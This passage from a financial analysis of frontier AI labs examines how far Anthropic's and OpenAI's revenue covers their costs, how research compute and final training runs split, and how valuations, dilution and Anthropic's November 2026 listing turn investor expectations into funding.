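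The labs also book cloud sales differently, but this matters less. Reports of a $70 billion run rate for OpenAI suggest that booking partner sales in full would add about 40% to its revenue and the same dollar amount to its costs. Its third-quarter coverage would be 56% instead of 48%. If Anthropic deducted all its sales and marketing costs from revenue, which is more than net booking would require, its first-half coverage would fall only from 96% to 95%. Taking the same sum out of revenue and costs barely changes the ratio when the two are nearly equal.

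Some of OpenAI's customers are also its investors. Zitron found that SoftBank paid OpenAI $867 million in 2025 and Microsoft paid $303 million. If OpenAI booked both sums as revenue, they made up about 9% of its revenue that year, and payments from everyone else covered 35% of its costs.

These corrections don't change the broad result. Money raised on investors' expectations paid for most of Anthropic's operations through 2025, and it still pays for more than half of OpenAI's, even on adjusted figures. Anthropic's customers now pay for nearly all of its current operations, so it relies on investors' expectations mainly for the compute it has promised to buy.

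About $69.8 billion of those commitments falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter was about $9.8 billion, or $39 billion a year. If that rises to $70 billion and other costs stay at their third-quarter pace, excluding a one-off charge, Anthropic would need about $93 billion of revenue to break even, 37% more than its third-quarter pace. Sacra's $80 billion estimate for the end of October would close about half of that gap. Anthropic would probably need more than $93 billion, since partners' fees rise with sales and it also buys compute beyond its commitments. Breaking even over the coming year still looks achievable, but it is less clear that revenue will cover the larger contracts that start later.

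### Anthropic's operating profit and its $80.7 billion net loss

Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026, and lost $567 million in the third. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* lists two unusual costs in the third quarter, a $2 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches donations and $5 billion of short-term computing capacity.

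Anthropic called the short-term compute a primary driver of the loss, but the donation charge alone was large enough to cause it. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion and its coverage would have been 109%, the same as in the second quarter. Even without the charge, the margin would not have improved despite a 47% rise in sales, because the short-term compute was expensive.

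Anthropic tracks its revenue per dollar spent on compute, which it calls compute efficiency. Tom's Hardware put the figure at $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025. It rose to about $0.67 in the last quarter of that year and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Anthropic had ordered most of this compute before demand surged, so its compute bill nearly doubled between those two quarters while revenue rose more than fivefold. In the third quarter of 2026, the ratio fell to about $1.70.

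This makes it hard to treat the second quarter as typical. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, told Yahoo Finance that Anthropic might be profitable for another quarter or two before returning to losses. Mowshowitz calls the company profitable, citing its positive cash flow in the first half. Both can be right, because the cash flow figure doesn't account for share-based pay and for compute that Anthropic has yet to receive.

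Press reports also disagree about the third-quarter adjusted margin. Bloomberg's early figure, which Mowshowitz relayed, was 11%, and the figure in the amended prospectus was about 15%. The higher figure fits the other accounts better. It implies that Anthropic excluded about $3.1 billion of costs. Subtracting the donation charge leaves $1.1 billion for share-based pay, in line with the $2.2 billion Anthropic recorded over the previous two quarters.

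Anthropic's net loss has little to do with whether its revenue covers its spending. In the second quarter, the company had an operating profit of almost $1 billion but a net loss of $66.3 billion, because investors valued it much more highly in a late-May funding round, which raised the value of its convertible notes. The half-year loss of $80.7 billion consists of a $0.7 billion operating loss, $72.4 billion from revaluing the notes and about $7.7 billion of other items below the operating line. Mowshowitz regards the notes as effectively converted already. Once they formally become shares, Anthropic will no longer have to revalue them.

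OpenAI's accounts for 2025 show the same effect. Its net loss was $60.4 billion, of which $41.6 billion came from revaluing convertible interests and warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price). Part of the net loss belongs to other owners within the group, which leaves $38.5 billion for OpenAI itself. Zitron's headline, an almost eightfold rise in losses, uses the $38.5 billion figure. The operating loss rose 2.4 times while revenue rose 3.5 times. Zitron's doubt that OpenAI can become profitable is reasonable, because the company lost almost $21 billion on its operations, but the eightfold rise is poor evidence for it.

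### Serving, research, final training runs and staff

The table below splits each lab's operating costs. Anthropic's figures come from Tom's Hardware's analysis of the prospectus, except for total research and development, which is calculated backwards from OnlyCFO's adjusted gross margin. OpenAI's figures come from the leaked accounts. The periods differ because OpenAI's 2026 costs have not leaked in this detail.

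| Cost | Anthropic, first half of 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers (cost of revenue) | $2.4 billion (14%) | $7.5 billion (22%) |
| Sales and marketing | $3.2 billion (19%) | $5.7 billion (17%) |
| Research and development: compute | At least $5.9 billion (35%) | $10.6 billion paid to Microsoft (31%) |
| Research and development: staff and other costs | At most $3.8 billion (22%) | $8.6 billion, including other suppliers' compute (25%) |
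| Administration and other | About $1.7 billion (10%) | $1.6 billion (5%) |
| Total | $17.0 billion | $34.0 billion |

Anthropic reached 96% coverage by earning far more from each dollar it spent on serving customers, not by spending a smaller share of its budget on research. Research and development takes about 57% of costs at both labs. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic kept 12 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, and 2 cents after partner fees and marketing as well. A year later it kept 85 cents and 66 cents. Over that year, serving costs rose about 2.3 times while revenue rose 14 times.

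Even Anthropic seems not to have expected this so soon. DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, 2028’de 70 milyar dolar gelir hedefliyor*, a second-hand 2025 account, reported that the company's gross margin was −94% in 2024 and that it projected 77% for 2028. Labs define gross margin differently, so the comparison is rough.

The 85% also depends on how Anthropic divides compute costs between serving and research. It runs all of its chips as one shared pool and does not disclose how it makes the split. If half of the compute counted as research had been used for serving, the gross margin would have been about 67%. Tom's Hardware adds that a capacity shortage limited how much Anthropic could serve, which would have held serving costs down. Total coverage does not depend on how costs are split, because moving a cost from one line to another leaves the total unchanged.

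OpenAI also has to pay for a large free audience, a cost Anthropic largely avoids. OpenAI told investors that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers in the third quarter of 2026, or 8.5% of weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The remaining users cost OpenAI money but pay no subscription. OpenAI can earn revenue from them through advertising, which it expects to raise its margins. Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic spent at most $640 million, or 4% of its costs, on free access to Claude in the first half of 2026.

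Neither lab reports its total staff costs, although Anthropic's share-based pay alone was more than $400,000 per employee over the six months. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. That is consistent with the split above, in which staff and other non-compute items were at most 39% of Anthropic's research and development spending. Compute also cost more than staff in an Epoch AI comparison of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, according to a summary by the investor site Longport. Its Anthropic figures came from press reports and predate the prospectus.

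Labs use most of their research compute for work other than final training runs, which produce the models they release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes the work that comes before a final run: researchers run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data, test ideas before committing to them, and train models that the company never releases. Epoch AI estimated that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final runs.

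More recently, Denain and Wu also found, using the companies' stock market filings, that final training runs were a minority of research compute at MiniMax and Z.ai. Cunningham and colleagues describe the ratios as similar to OpenAI's, and cite another 2026 estimate with similar ratios for OLMo 3, a family of openly published models. Anthropic has not published such a split. If final runs took 10% of its research compute spending, they would have cost about $0.6 billion in the first half of 2026, less than 4% of its operating costs. Zitron suggests that the $10.6 billion OpenAI paid Microsoft for research and development was most likely the cost of training its models. By Epoch's ratio, only about $1 billion of that would have gone to final runs.

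### Does each model pay for itself?

A common defence of the labs' losses is that a year's accounts mix two generations of models. The revenue comes from a model the lab developed last year, while the research costs are for a larger model it will sell next year. Each model could be a good investment even though the company reports a loss every year.

Suppose that every model earns back twice its development cost in the following year, after the cost of serving and selling it. The lab spends four times as much on each new model as on the last one, until year 4, when it holds the budget steady. In billions of dollars:

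| Year | Developing the next model | Revenue from the current model | Serving and selling it | Operating result | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0% |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 60% |
| 3 | 16 | 12 | 4 | −8 | 60% |
| 4 | 16 | 48 | 16 | +16 | 150% |

The first model cost $1 billion to develop and earned $2 billion after the costs of serving and selling it. The second cost $4 billion and earned $8 billion. Yet the lab's loss quadrupled between years 2 and 3, and revenue covered 60% of its spending in both years. The loss disappeared as soon as the development budget stopped growing.

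Let C be last year's development cost, r the amount that each dollar of it earns back this year, and g the factor by which the development budget grows. This year's operating result is then (r − g) × C. A lab with excellent models can lose money because g is larger than r. A lab can also lose money because its models are poor investments, with r below 1. Outsiders can't distinguish these cases from the total loss alone, so anyone who defends the losses as a result of growth has to show that r is above 1.

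In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was enough to pay for its research and development, with slightly more than it needed before administrative costs. Research and development spending had risen about fivefold in a year (g = 5), from roughly $2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $9.7 billion. After serving, partner fees and marketing, Anthropic had $10.7 billion left, about 5.5 times the research budget of a year earlier (r = 5.5).

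The answer is the same under a stricter test that counts all of Anthropic's operating costs. Including the copyright settlement, these came to about $9.3 billion in the second half of 2025, and the $10.7 billion repaid them within six months. Anthropic would have failed this test a year earlier. It kept 2 cents in the dollar in the first half of 2025, or roughly $20 million, against operating costs of $3.4 billion in 2024.

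OpenAI's accounts so far do not support the argument that research pays for itself. It spent $7.8 billion on research and development in 2024, but its 2025 revenue exceeded its serving costs by only $5.6 billion, and after sales and marketing it had nothing left. To cover its $19.2 billion of 2025 research from the roughly $35 billion of revenue it expects for 2026, it would have to keep about 55 cents of each dollar after paying for serving, sales and marketing. In 2025 it kept 43 cents after serving costs alone.

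The answer for OpenAI changes if only final training runs count as the cost of a model. At a tenth of the 2024 research budget, those runs would cost about $0.8 billion, which the next year's $5.6 billion repaid seven times over. But this count leaves out the experiments that made the final run work. Some of those experiments will also help later models, so charging them all to the next model somewhat overstates its cost. Leaving them out is much less accurate, because OpenAI has to pay for them every year.

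Even if the calculation shows a profit, the lab may be unable to collect it. In the example, the lab reaches year 4 by holding its development budget steady and customers keep buying, but real customers might leave for a rival whose budget is still growing. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from recent models, so a lab that stopped developing new ones would probably have only a short time to profit from its existing models. How short depends on what competitors do, which can't be determined from accounts.

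Staying near break-even also depends on Anthropic's r remaining high while g does. In the third quarter its revenue grew at a pace of about 4.6x a year, a little below the fivefold growth in its research budget. If that pattern lasted and margins stayed the same, losses would return even if no model was a bad investment.

### Labs with a parent company

Google, Meta and xAI do not report how much of their spending on AI models they recover in revenue from those models, and outsiders cannot calculate it. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, and xAI is part of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Their executives can spend profits from other businesses on AI without first convincing new investors. Existing shareholders give up those profits, but they have no funding round in which to refuse.

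Even these companies now seek outside money. Meta was aiming to raise up to $95 billion in its largest-ever share sale, and SpaceX agreed to a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease AI chips and servers, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). Large profits can delay a parent company's dependence on investors' expectations, but AI spending has grown large enough to make even profitable parents depend on them again.

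Some labs' parent companies also earn money from rival labs. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that, according to SpaceX's prospectus, Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, for access to its AI supercomputers. SpaceX is the parent of xAI, whose models compete with Anthropic's Claude. Google rents chips to Anthropic and resells Claude models.

Money that a lab raises from investors can therefore become a cloud company's customer revenue. OpenAI's expenses with Microsoft were $17.2 billion in 2025, more than its $13.1 billion in revenue from all customers, so investors must have supplied part of what Microsoft received. When labs whose revenue covers little of their spending are among a cloud company's biggest buyers, its AI sales are weaker evidence of demand from final users than they appear.

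### The listed Chinese developers

MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Osawa's *Two IPO-Bound AI Model Developers Reveal Their Losses* describes them as smaller firms without an older business to pay for their models. Their position is closer to Anthropic's in 2024 than to Google's.

Zhipu had revenue of 191 million yuan and a net loss of 2.4 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, according to Caixin Global (2026). Its revenue covered about 7% of its spending if the net loss is used in place of the operating loss. Coverage would be higher if the net loss includes revaluations like Anthropic's, which can be large. MiniMax lost 12.76 billion yuan in 2025, but only 1.92 billion yuan excluding changes in the value of its financial liabilities, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026). Those changes made up about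 85% of its net loss, compared with 90% of Anthropic's in the first half of 2026.

MiniMax owns no training clusters and rents its compute from Chinese and Singaporean cloud suppliers, according to the prospectus cited in ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*. Because a company that rents compute pays for its experiments as it runs them, its research compute is probably easier to find in its accounts than that of a company that owns data centres and spreads their cost over several years. This is partly why the Chinese filings are useful to Denain and Wu, although Zhipu and MiniMax are so much smaller than OpenAI that their ratios may not hold at its scale.

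The Chinese firms also have much less outside money to cover a shortfall. MiniMax, Zhipu and two Chinese chip makers together raised about $2.3 billion from their Hong Kong listings, less than OpenAI's average monthly adjusted operating loss of $3.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

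## How expectations become money through the sale of shares

Frontier AI labs have covered most of their spending beyond revenue by selling shares. Investors pay now for a fraction of a lab's future profits, so the amount it can raise this year depends on the profits they expect it to make in the 2030s.

### From expected profits to a price

Investors start with the free cash flow they expect each year, meaning the cash left after running costs and equipment. A dollar that should arrive in 2031 is worth less to them than a dollar today, because they could invest today's dollar elsewhere and because the later one may never come. They mark it down at a discount rate. For shares, this rate is the cost of capital, the yearly return that buyers require before they part with their money. The sum of the marked-down amounts is the present value:

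V = CF₁/(1 + r) + CF₂/(1 + r)² + CF₃/(1 + r)³ + …

The value of a company today, V, is the sum of the free cash flows that investors expect in future years, each discounted to the present at an annual rate r. If cash flow grows at a constant rate g for ever, and g is below r, then V = CF₁/(r − g), where CF₁ is the free cash flow expected next year.

Take a company that investors expect to produce $10 billion next year:

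| Case | Growth (g) | Discount rate (r) | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 15% | 10 ÷ 0.10 | $100 billion |
| Investors expect faster growth | 10% | 15% | 10 ÷ 0.05 | $200 billion |
| Investors accept a lower return | 5% | 10% | 10 ÷ 0.05 | $200 billion |

Next year's cash flow is the same in every row. The value doubles when investors expect faster growth in later years. It also doubles, from the same starting point, when they accept a lower return instead, which could happen because interest rates fell. At the starting point, about 63% of the value comes from cash flows more than five years away, and with the faster growth that share is 80%.

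The early cash flows can be negative. When OpenAI raised money at a $300 billion valuation in March 2025, it did not expect to generate cash until 2029, when it projected $125 billion in yearly revenue, according to Business Today's *OpenAI lands historic $40 billion investment led by SoftBank* (2025). Those investors paid entirely for cash they expected the company to generate from 2029 onwards. A lab's shares can also have value without dividends. Anthropic does not expect to pay any "in the foreseeable future", as Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reported. Its shareholders can sell to somebody who expects the later cash flows, at a price that depends on the buyer's forecast.

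### Dilution is what the money costs

Suppose the same company wants $20 billion for compute and creates new shares to sell. The buyers receive this fraction of the company:

share sold = cash raised ÷ (valuation before the sale + cash raised)

The sum in brackets is the post-money valuation. If investors think the company is worth $100 billion, it has to give up 20/120, or 16.7%, to raise $20 billion. If they think it is worth $200 billion, it gives up 20/220, or 9.1%. It could also sell the same 16.7% at the higher valuation and collect $40 billion, which doubles the budget for chips without reducing the owners' stake any further.

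When a company worth $100 billion sells $20 billion of new shares at a fair price, its existing owners lose nothing on the day of the sale. They held all of a $100 billion company and now hold 83.3% of one worth $120 billion, which is also $100 billion. But if buyers undervalued the company and it was worth $200 billion before the sale, the owners now hold 83.3% of $220 billion, about $183 billion, and have transferred $17 billion to the new shareholders. If buyers overvalued the company, the existing owners gain at the new shareholders' expense. Founders who are more optimistic than the market therefore see shares as an expensive way to raise money, but they still sell them if they think the compute will earn more than the dilution costs.

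Labs also give staff shares in place of some cash pay. OpenAI's pay in shares was $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, on top of its $10.9 billion adjusted operating loss, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, citing CNBC. This brings in no cash, but it saves OpenAI what it would otherwise have paid in salaries.

### Anthropic's listing in November 2026

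An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the general public. In a private funding round, a few investors negotiate in confidence. In an IPO, the company publishes a prospectus, its banks collect orders across a price range, and the company then sets one price for all buyers.

Anthropic first offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78. By then, estimates of its value had dropped from as much as $2 trillion in early October, but orders were still large. According to CNBC figures in Gulf News' *Hot demand lifts Anthropic IPO price to $83 a share*, institutions asked for about $400 billion of shares and individuals for about $100 billion, roughly eight times what was on offer. These totals overstate how much investors wanted to own, because those who expect to get only part of their order have a reason to ask for more than they want. BlackRock, the world's largest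 asset manager, got about half of the roughly $10 billion it requested, Hindustan Times reported, and a Texas entrepreneur got four of the 200 shares he had asked for.

On 18 November Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 and enlarged the offering to 980 million shares. The press put the proceeds at $81 billion, a figure that includes money Anthropic did not receive and leaves out money it did:

| Source of the shares | Shares | Value at $83 | Who received the cash |
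|---|---|---|---|
| New shares in the offering | 956.4 million | $79.4 billion | Anthropic |
| Existing shares | 23.6 million | $2.0 billion | The seven co-founders |
| Extra new shares for the banks | 147.0 million | $12.2 billion | Anthropic |
| Private placement | About 313 million | $26.0 billion | Anthropic |

The third row comes from an option that companies usually grant to the banks running an IPO, which lets them buy more shares at the offer price for 30 days. The banks profit from using it if the shares trade above that price. They had used all of it by the time the sale closed on 20 November, according to Anthropic (2026). In the private placement, Anthropic separately sold non-voting shares at the offer price to seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Several of them sell Anthropic computing capacity, so part of this money will return to them as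 revenue. Anthropic raised $117.6 billion in total before fees, enough to pay for about 20 months of operating costs at the third-quarter rate without any revenue.

The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, reached $115 and closed at about $97.17, 17% above the $83 offer price, according to The Paypers (2026). The Nasdaq composite index fell 2.3% that day. Anthropic received $83 a share regardless of the trading price. At the closing price, the same shares would have brought in about $20 billion more, and that gain went to the investors who had received shares at the offer price. Companies often accept some underpricing to reduce the risk that an offering fails to sell, but the amount here was very large in dollars.

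Press reports valued Anthropic at either $1.1 trillion or $1.5 trillion at its IPO, and both figures are correct because they count different shares. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026) counts 13.2 billion shares in existence after the sale, worth $1.1 trillion. It then adds 1.77 billion employee options, 1.07 billion shares that staff have yet to earn and 2.05 billion that Anthropic has set aside for future grants. This "fully diluted" total is worth $1.5 trillion, the figure in Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Investors in the May 2026 round paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share at a valuation of $965 billion, which implies 16.4 billion shares. That is more than existed even after the IPO, so the May valuation must also include shares that had not been issued, and $1.5 trillion is the right figure to compare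 with it.

Chief executive Dario Amodei's holding shows the effect of dilution. He sold 1.4% of his shares, but his stake in the Class A stock, the kind the public can buy, fell from 3.6% to 3.2%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. New shares account for most of the fall. His remaining shares were worth about $19.7 billion at the offer price, compared with $14.2 billion for his original holding at the May price.

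### The rounds compared

The listing continued a pattern from the company's private rounds. Anthropic raised $3.5 billion in March 2025, according to SV Daily's *Anthropic Valued at $61.5 Billion With $3.5 Billion in New Funding* (2025). Caproasia lists the later rounds up to February 2026, when Anthropic raised $30 billion, a figure that Daily Sabah's *OpenAI raises eye-watering $122B for valuation of $852B* confirms. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reports the May round.

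Anthropic (2025) gave the first two run rates when it announced its September 2025 round. Those from the end of 2025 to May 2026 come from Rolfes (2026), *Anthropic*, an analyst's note for PitchBook, a data company that follows private firms. The October figure is from the share prospectus, as quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). OpenAI's run rate for March 2025 is interpolated between its end-2024 and June 2025 figures.

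| Round | Cash raised | Valuation | Share sold | Run rate | Revenue multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | 5.7% | About $1 billion (January) | 62 |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7.1% | $5 billion (August) | 37 |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Up to $15 billion | $350 billion | 4.3% | $9 billion (December) | 39 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | 7.9% | $14 billion | 27 |
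| Anthropic, May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | 6.7% | $47 billion | 21 |
| Anthropic, November 2026 (listing and placement) | $117.6 billion | $1.51 trillion | 7.8% | $81 billion (October) | 19 |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion | 13.3% | About $7.5 billion | 40 |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | 14.3% | $24 billion | 36 |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | $15 billion so far | $1.25 trillion | 1.2% | $50 billion | 25 |

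Anthropic sold between 4% and 8% of itself in each round, while the cash raised per round grew 34-fold. Someone who owned 1% before the March 2025 round and neither bought nor sold shares would now own about 0.66%, before counting shares issued to staff. Anthropic raised about $244 billion by selling that third of the company. Raising all of it in March 2025, at that round's price, would have meant selling about 81% of the company.

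OpenAI sold about twice as large a stake in each of its two large rounds, but the sums it announced included money that investors had only promised. Of the $40 billion announced in March 2025, it received $10 billion at once, and the other $30 billion depended largely on its becoming a for-profit company. Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation* (2026) describes the March 2026 total as "committed capital". The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round* (the headline is in Singapore dollars) reports that Amazon will pay $35 billion of that total only if OpenAI goes public or reaches artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Without Amazon's $35 billion, the round comes to $87 billion.

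The latest OpenAI round is far smaller. OpenAI first sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, then lowered its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, cited in Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). The first $11 billion arrived by 6 November, and CNBC's sources had put the total at $15 billion within a week. At the third-quarter rate, OpenAI's adjusted operating losses would use up $15 billion in about four months. OpenAI sold very little of the company in this round, but a high valuation helps pay for research only if enough investors will buy at that price.

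### Sales growth or a higher multiple?

A valuation can rise because the lab sells more or because investors pay more for each dollar of sales. Valuation equals run rate times revenue multiple, so the factor by which it grows between rounds equals the run-rate factor times the multiple factor. A multiple factor below 1 means investors paid less per dollar of annualised revenue than in the previous round.

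| Period | Valuation grew by | Run rate grew by | Multiple changed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March to September 2025 | 3.0x | 5.0x | 0.60x |
| Anthropic, September to November 2025 | 1.9x | 1.8x | 1.06x |
| Anthropic, November 2025 to February 2026 | 1.1x | 1.6x | 0.70x |
| Anthropic, February to May 2026 | 2.5x | 3.4x | 0.76x |
| Anthropic, May to November 2026 | 1.6x | 1.7x | 0.91x |
| **Anthropic, whole period** | **25x** | **81x** | **0.30x** |
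| OpenAI, March 2025 to March 2026 | 2.8x | 3.2x | 0.89x |
| OpenAI, March to November 2026 | 1.5x | 2.1x | 0.70x |
| **OpenAI, whole period** | **4.2x** | **6.7x** | **0.63x** |

Sales growth accounts for more than the whole rise in both labs' valuations. The ratio of valuation to sales fell in every period except autumn 2025, when Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to invest in Anthropic at $350 billion. The valuation and sales figures are not from exactly the same dates. Anthropic's March 2025 ratio is too high because it uses sales from January, which had grown by March, and its November 2025 ratio is too low because it uses the run rate from December. Neither error is large enough to change the overall result.

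Under the present-value formula, a company's multiple falls when the company grows as fast as its investors hoped, because less of the growth they paid for lies ahead. A falling multiple does not by itself indicate that investors lost faith, but it rules out the simplest version of a bubble, in which prices climb while the business stays the same size.

Expectations still account for most of the price. If Anthropic's sales grew only 3% a year from October's pace, it kept 30 to 35 cents of each dollar of sales as free cash flow (it keeps far less now), and investors required a 12% annual return, the company would be worth $270 to $315 billion, about a fifth of the offer price. Buyers paid the rest because they expected faster growth. The sales growth in the table also depended partly on expectations, because earlier investors' money bought the compute that made some of those sales possible.

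OpenAI's multiple is higher than Anthropic's, 25 compared with 19, mostly because the two labs count sales differently. If OpenAI counted its partners' share of sales as Anthropic does, its run rate would be nearer $70 billion and its multiple about 18. On that basis, investors seem to value a dollar of sales about equally at both labs, even though Anthropic comes close to covering its costs and OpenAI covers only about half. Either they expect OpenAI's margins to catch up, or the small group who bought OpenAI shares at a $1.25 trillion valuation is more optimistic than the public market.

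### The profits behind a price of $1.5 trillion

The present-value formula also works backwards, from a price to the profits that would justify it. Rolfes did this for Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in June 2026. He assumed that investors require a 12% annual return and that cash flow eventually grows 3% a year, and concluded that Anthropic would need $120 to $135 billion of free cash flow in 2030. If it kept 30% to 35% of revenue as free cash flow, it would need revenue of $345 to $450 billion.

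Applying his method to $1.5 trillion takes one further assumption, that Anthropic spends all its cash on growth until the end of 2030 and has none left over for shareholders before then. An investor who requires 12% a year needs the company to be worth 1.5 × 1.12⁴, or $2.36 trillion, at that point. With 3% growth from then on, free cash flow in 2030 has to be 2.36 × 0.09 ÷ 1.03, or about $206 billion. At Rolfes's margins that takes $590 to $690 billion of revenue, seven to nine times the October run rate. Different assumptions change the answer a good deal:

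| Required return | Growth after 2030 | Free cash flow needed in 2030 | Revenue needed in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 3% a year | $206 billion | $590–690 billion |
| 10% | 3% a year | $149 billion | $430–500 billion |
| 15% | 3% a year | $306 billion | $870–1,020 billion |
| 12% | 20% a year for five years, then 3% | $106 billion | $300–350 billion |

The last row probably has the most realistic growth rate, because a company whose sales have been multiplying is unlikely to slow suddenly to 3% growth. Even in that row, Anthropic would need about 16 times its annualized free cash flow from the first half of 2026, when it generated $3.4 billion.

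Expected cash flow is an average over good and bad outcomes. Investors who see a one-in-four chance of $800 billion a year and a three-in-four chance of almost nothing also expect about $200 billion a year, so a buyer at $83 can think Anthropic will probably disappoint.

Rolfes worried most about Anthropic's gross margin, which turned out to be higher than he estimated. He had put it at about 44% by subtracting compute spending from revenue, and thought a margin under 35% would cut the company's value by at least 70%. The prospectus later gave 85%, because research compute does not count against gross margin. How much cash reaches shareholders therefore depends mostly on how much Anthropic must keep spending on research to hold its position. If it could eventually keep 45% of revenue, the top of Rolfes's optimistic scenario, the revenue needed for the first row would be about $460 billion.

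On the first row's assumptions, OpenAI would need about $172 billion of free cash flow in 2030 to justify its $1.25 trillion valuation. Together the two labs would need $1.1 to $1.3 trillion of revenue, or growth of roughly 70% to 75% a year from about $130 billion now. Their combined sales have at least tripled every year since 2023, and two more years at that rate would nearly reach the required revenue. Buyers at these prices therefore either expect growth to slow soon or doubt that much of the revenue will become profit.

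### Would competition take the profits?

Many sceptics accept that AI will be very valuable but doubt that the labs will keep much of the value. Water and electricity are essential, yet most companies that sell them earn modest profits. Leading labs rent similar chips and train on much the same public data. If models take over more of the research, each lab's systems will look for improvements in the same places, and rival models may become close to interchangeable. Customers would then choose the cheapest, and prices would fall towards the cost of running the models, leaving nothing to cover the cost of developing them.

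A lab with a high gross margin can still lose money if competition drives down its prices. If competition had halved Anthropic's prices in the first half of 2026 and usage had not risen, its revenue would have been $8.1 billion and its gross margin would still have been about 70%. But after $2.4 billion of serving costs, it would have had $5.7 billion left, less than the $9.7 billion it spent on research and development.

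Supporters of the valuations reply that customers switch less readily than a comparison of models suggests. Rolfes thinks that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in 6 to 12 months while the cost of switching lasts. A company that has built Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into its software testing and compliance rules has to redo that work to change supplier. Rolfes put Claude Code's share of business spending on AI coding at 54%. Labs also learn from how customers use their products, which gives the largest labs data that rivals can't buy. Very few companies can afford to develop the next generation of models, so the market may settle into a handful of sellers rather than enough competition to drive profits to zero.

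The evidence so far doesn't fully support either side. Anthropic earned an 85% gross margin, which interchangeable products do not earn, but it did so during a shortage of computing capacity, which tends to keep prices up. Some developers moved to OpenAI within weeks of GPT-6's release, though large businesses probably switch more slowly. OpenAI has told investors that it may cut its prices further, according to The Paypers. Anthropic warned investors that customers could switch to cheaper or open-source models, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its models learn to improve themselves. On that reading, Anthropic does not think switching costs are enough to keep its customers.

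Switching costs may well protect margins for a few years. But the prices above depend on margins in the 2030s, when models may have changed many times, and the sceptics' argument seems harder to answer for that period.

### What a lab gains and gives up by going public

Listing gives a lab access to far more investors. About $110 billion of OpenAI's $122 billion round came from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, so it had to satisfy each of them. Anthropic's offering drew on pension funds, asset managers and individuals, and the technology companies in its private placement supplied only about 22% of the cash. When Anthropic began preparing to list, Reuters and the Financial Times pointed out that listed shares are also useful for buying other companies, according to Investor.bg's *Anthropic планира листване още през 2026 г*. Staff who accepted shares in place of salary can eventually sell them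 on an exchange. For OpenAI, a listing would also release Amazon's conditional $35 billion.

Even public markets can supply only so much money. US IPOs typically raise less than $50 billion a year, according to the investor Howard Marks, whom Freedom Bunker cites. Anthropic and SpaceX together raised about $200 billion within six months, counting Anthropic's private placement. OpenAI hopes to list in 2027 and will be asking many of the same investors for money.

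In return, a listed lab has to publish its accounts every quarter. Rivals can now see Anthropic's margins, and its customers can use them to bargain for discounts. A bad quarter will affect the share price within minutes, whereas OpenAI's investors negotiate a new price only when it raises money.

Anthropic gave up very little control. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and belongs to a company run by the seven founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, generally elects a majority of the directors. Most of the technology companies' shares have no votes. Public shareholders therefore cannot choose most of the board or outvote the founders. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic is also legally required to weigh its mission and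 the people it affects alongside shareholders' profits.

Some AI safety advocates protested the listing, arguing that Anthropic had abandoned its safety commitments. The voting rules prevent shareholders from forcing the company to put growth ahead of caution, but they do not remove the financial pressure. Anthropic has about $250 billion, assuming its operations have neither added nor used much cash since June, compared with about $900 billion of compute commitments and leases. It told investors that it may need more financing "sooner than expected". If it sells shares again, the lower the price, the more of the company it will have to give up or the less compute it will be able to buy.

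## Debt, leases, supplier investment and long-term compute contracts

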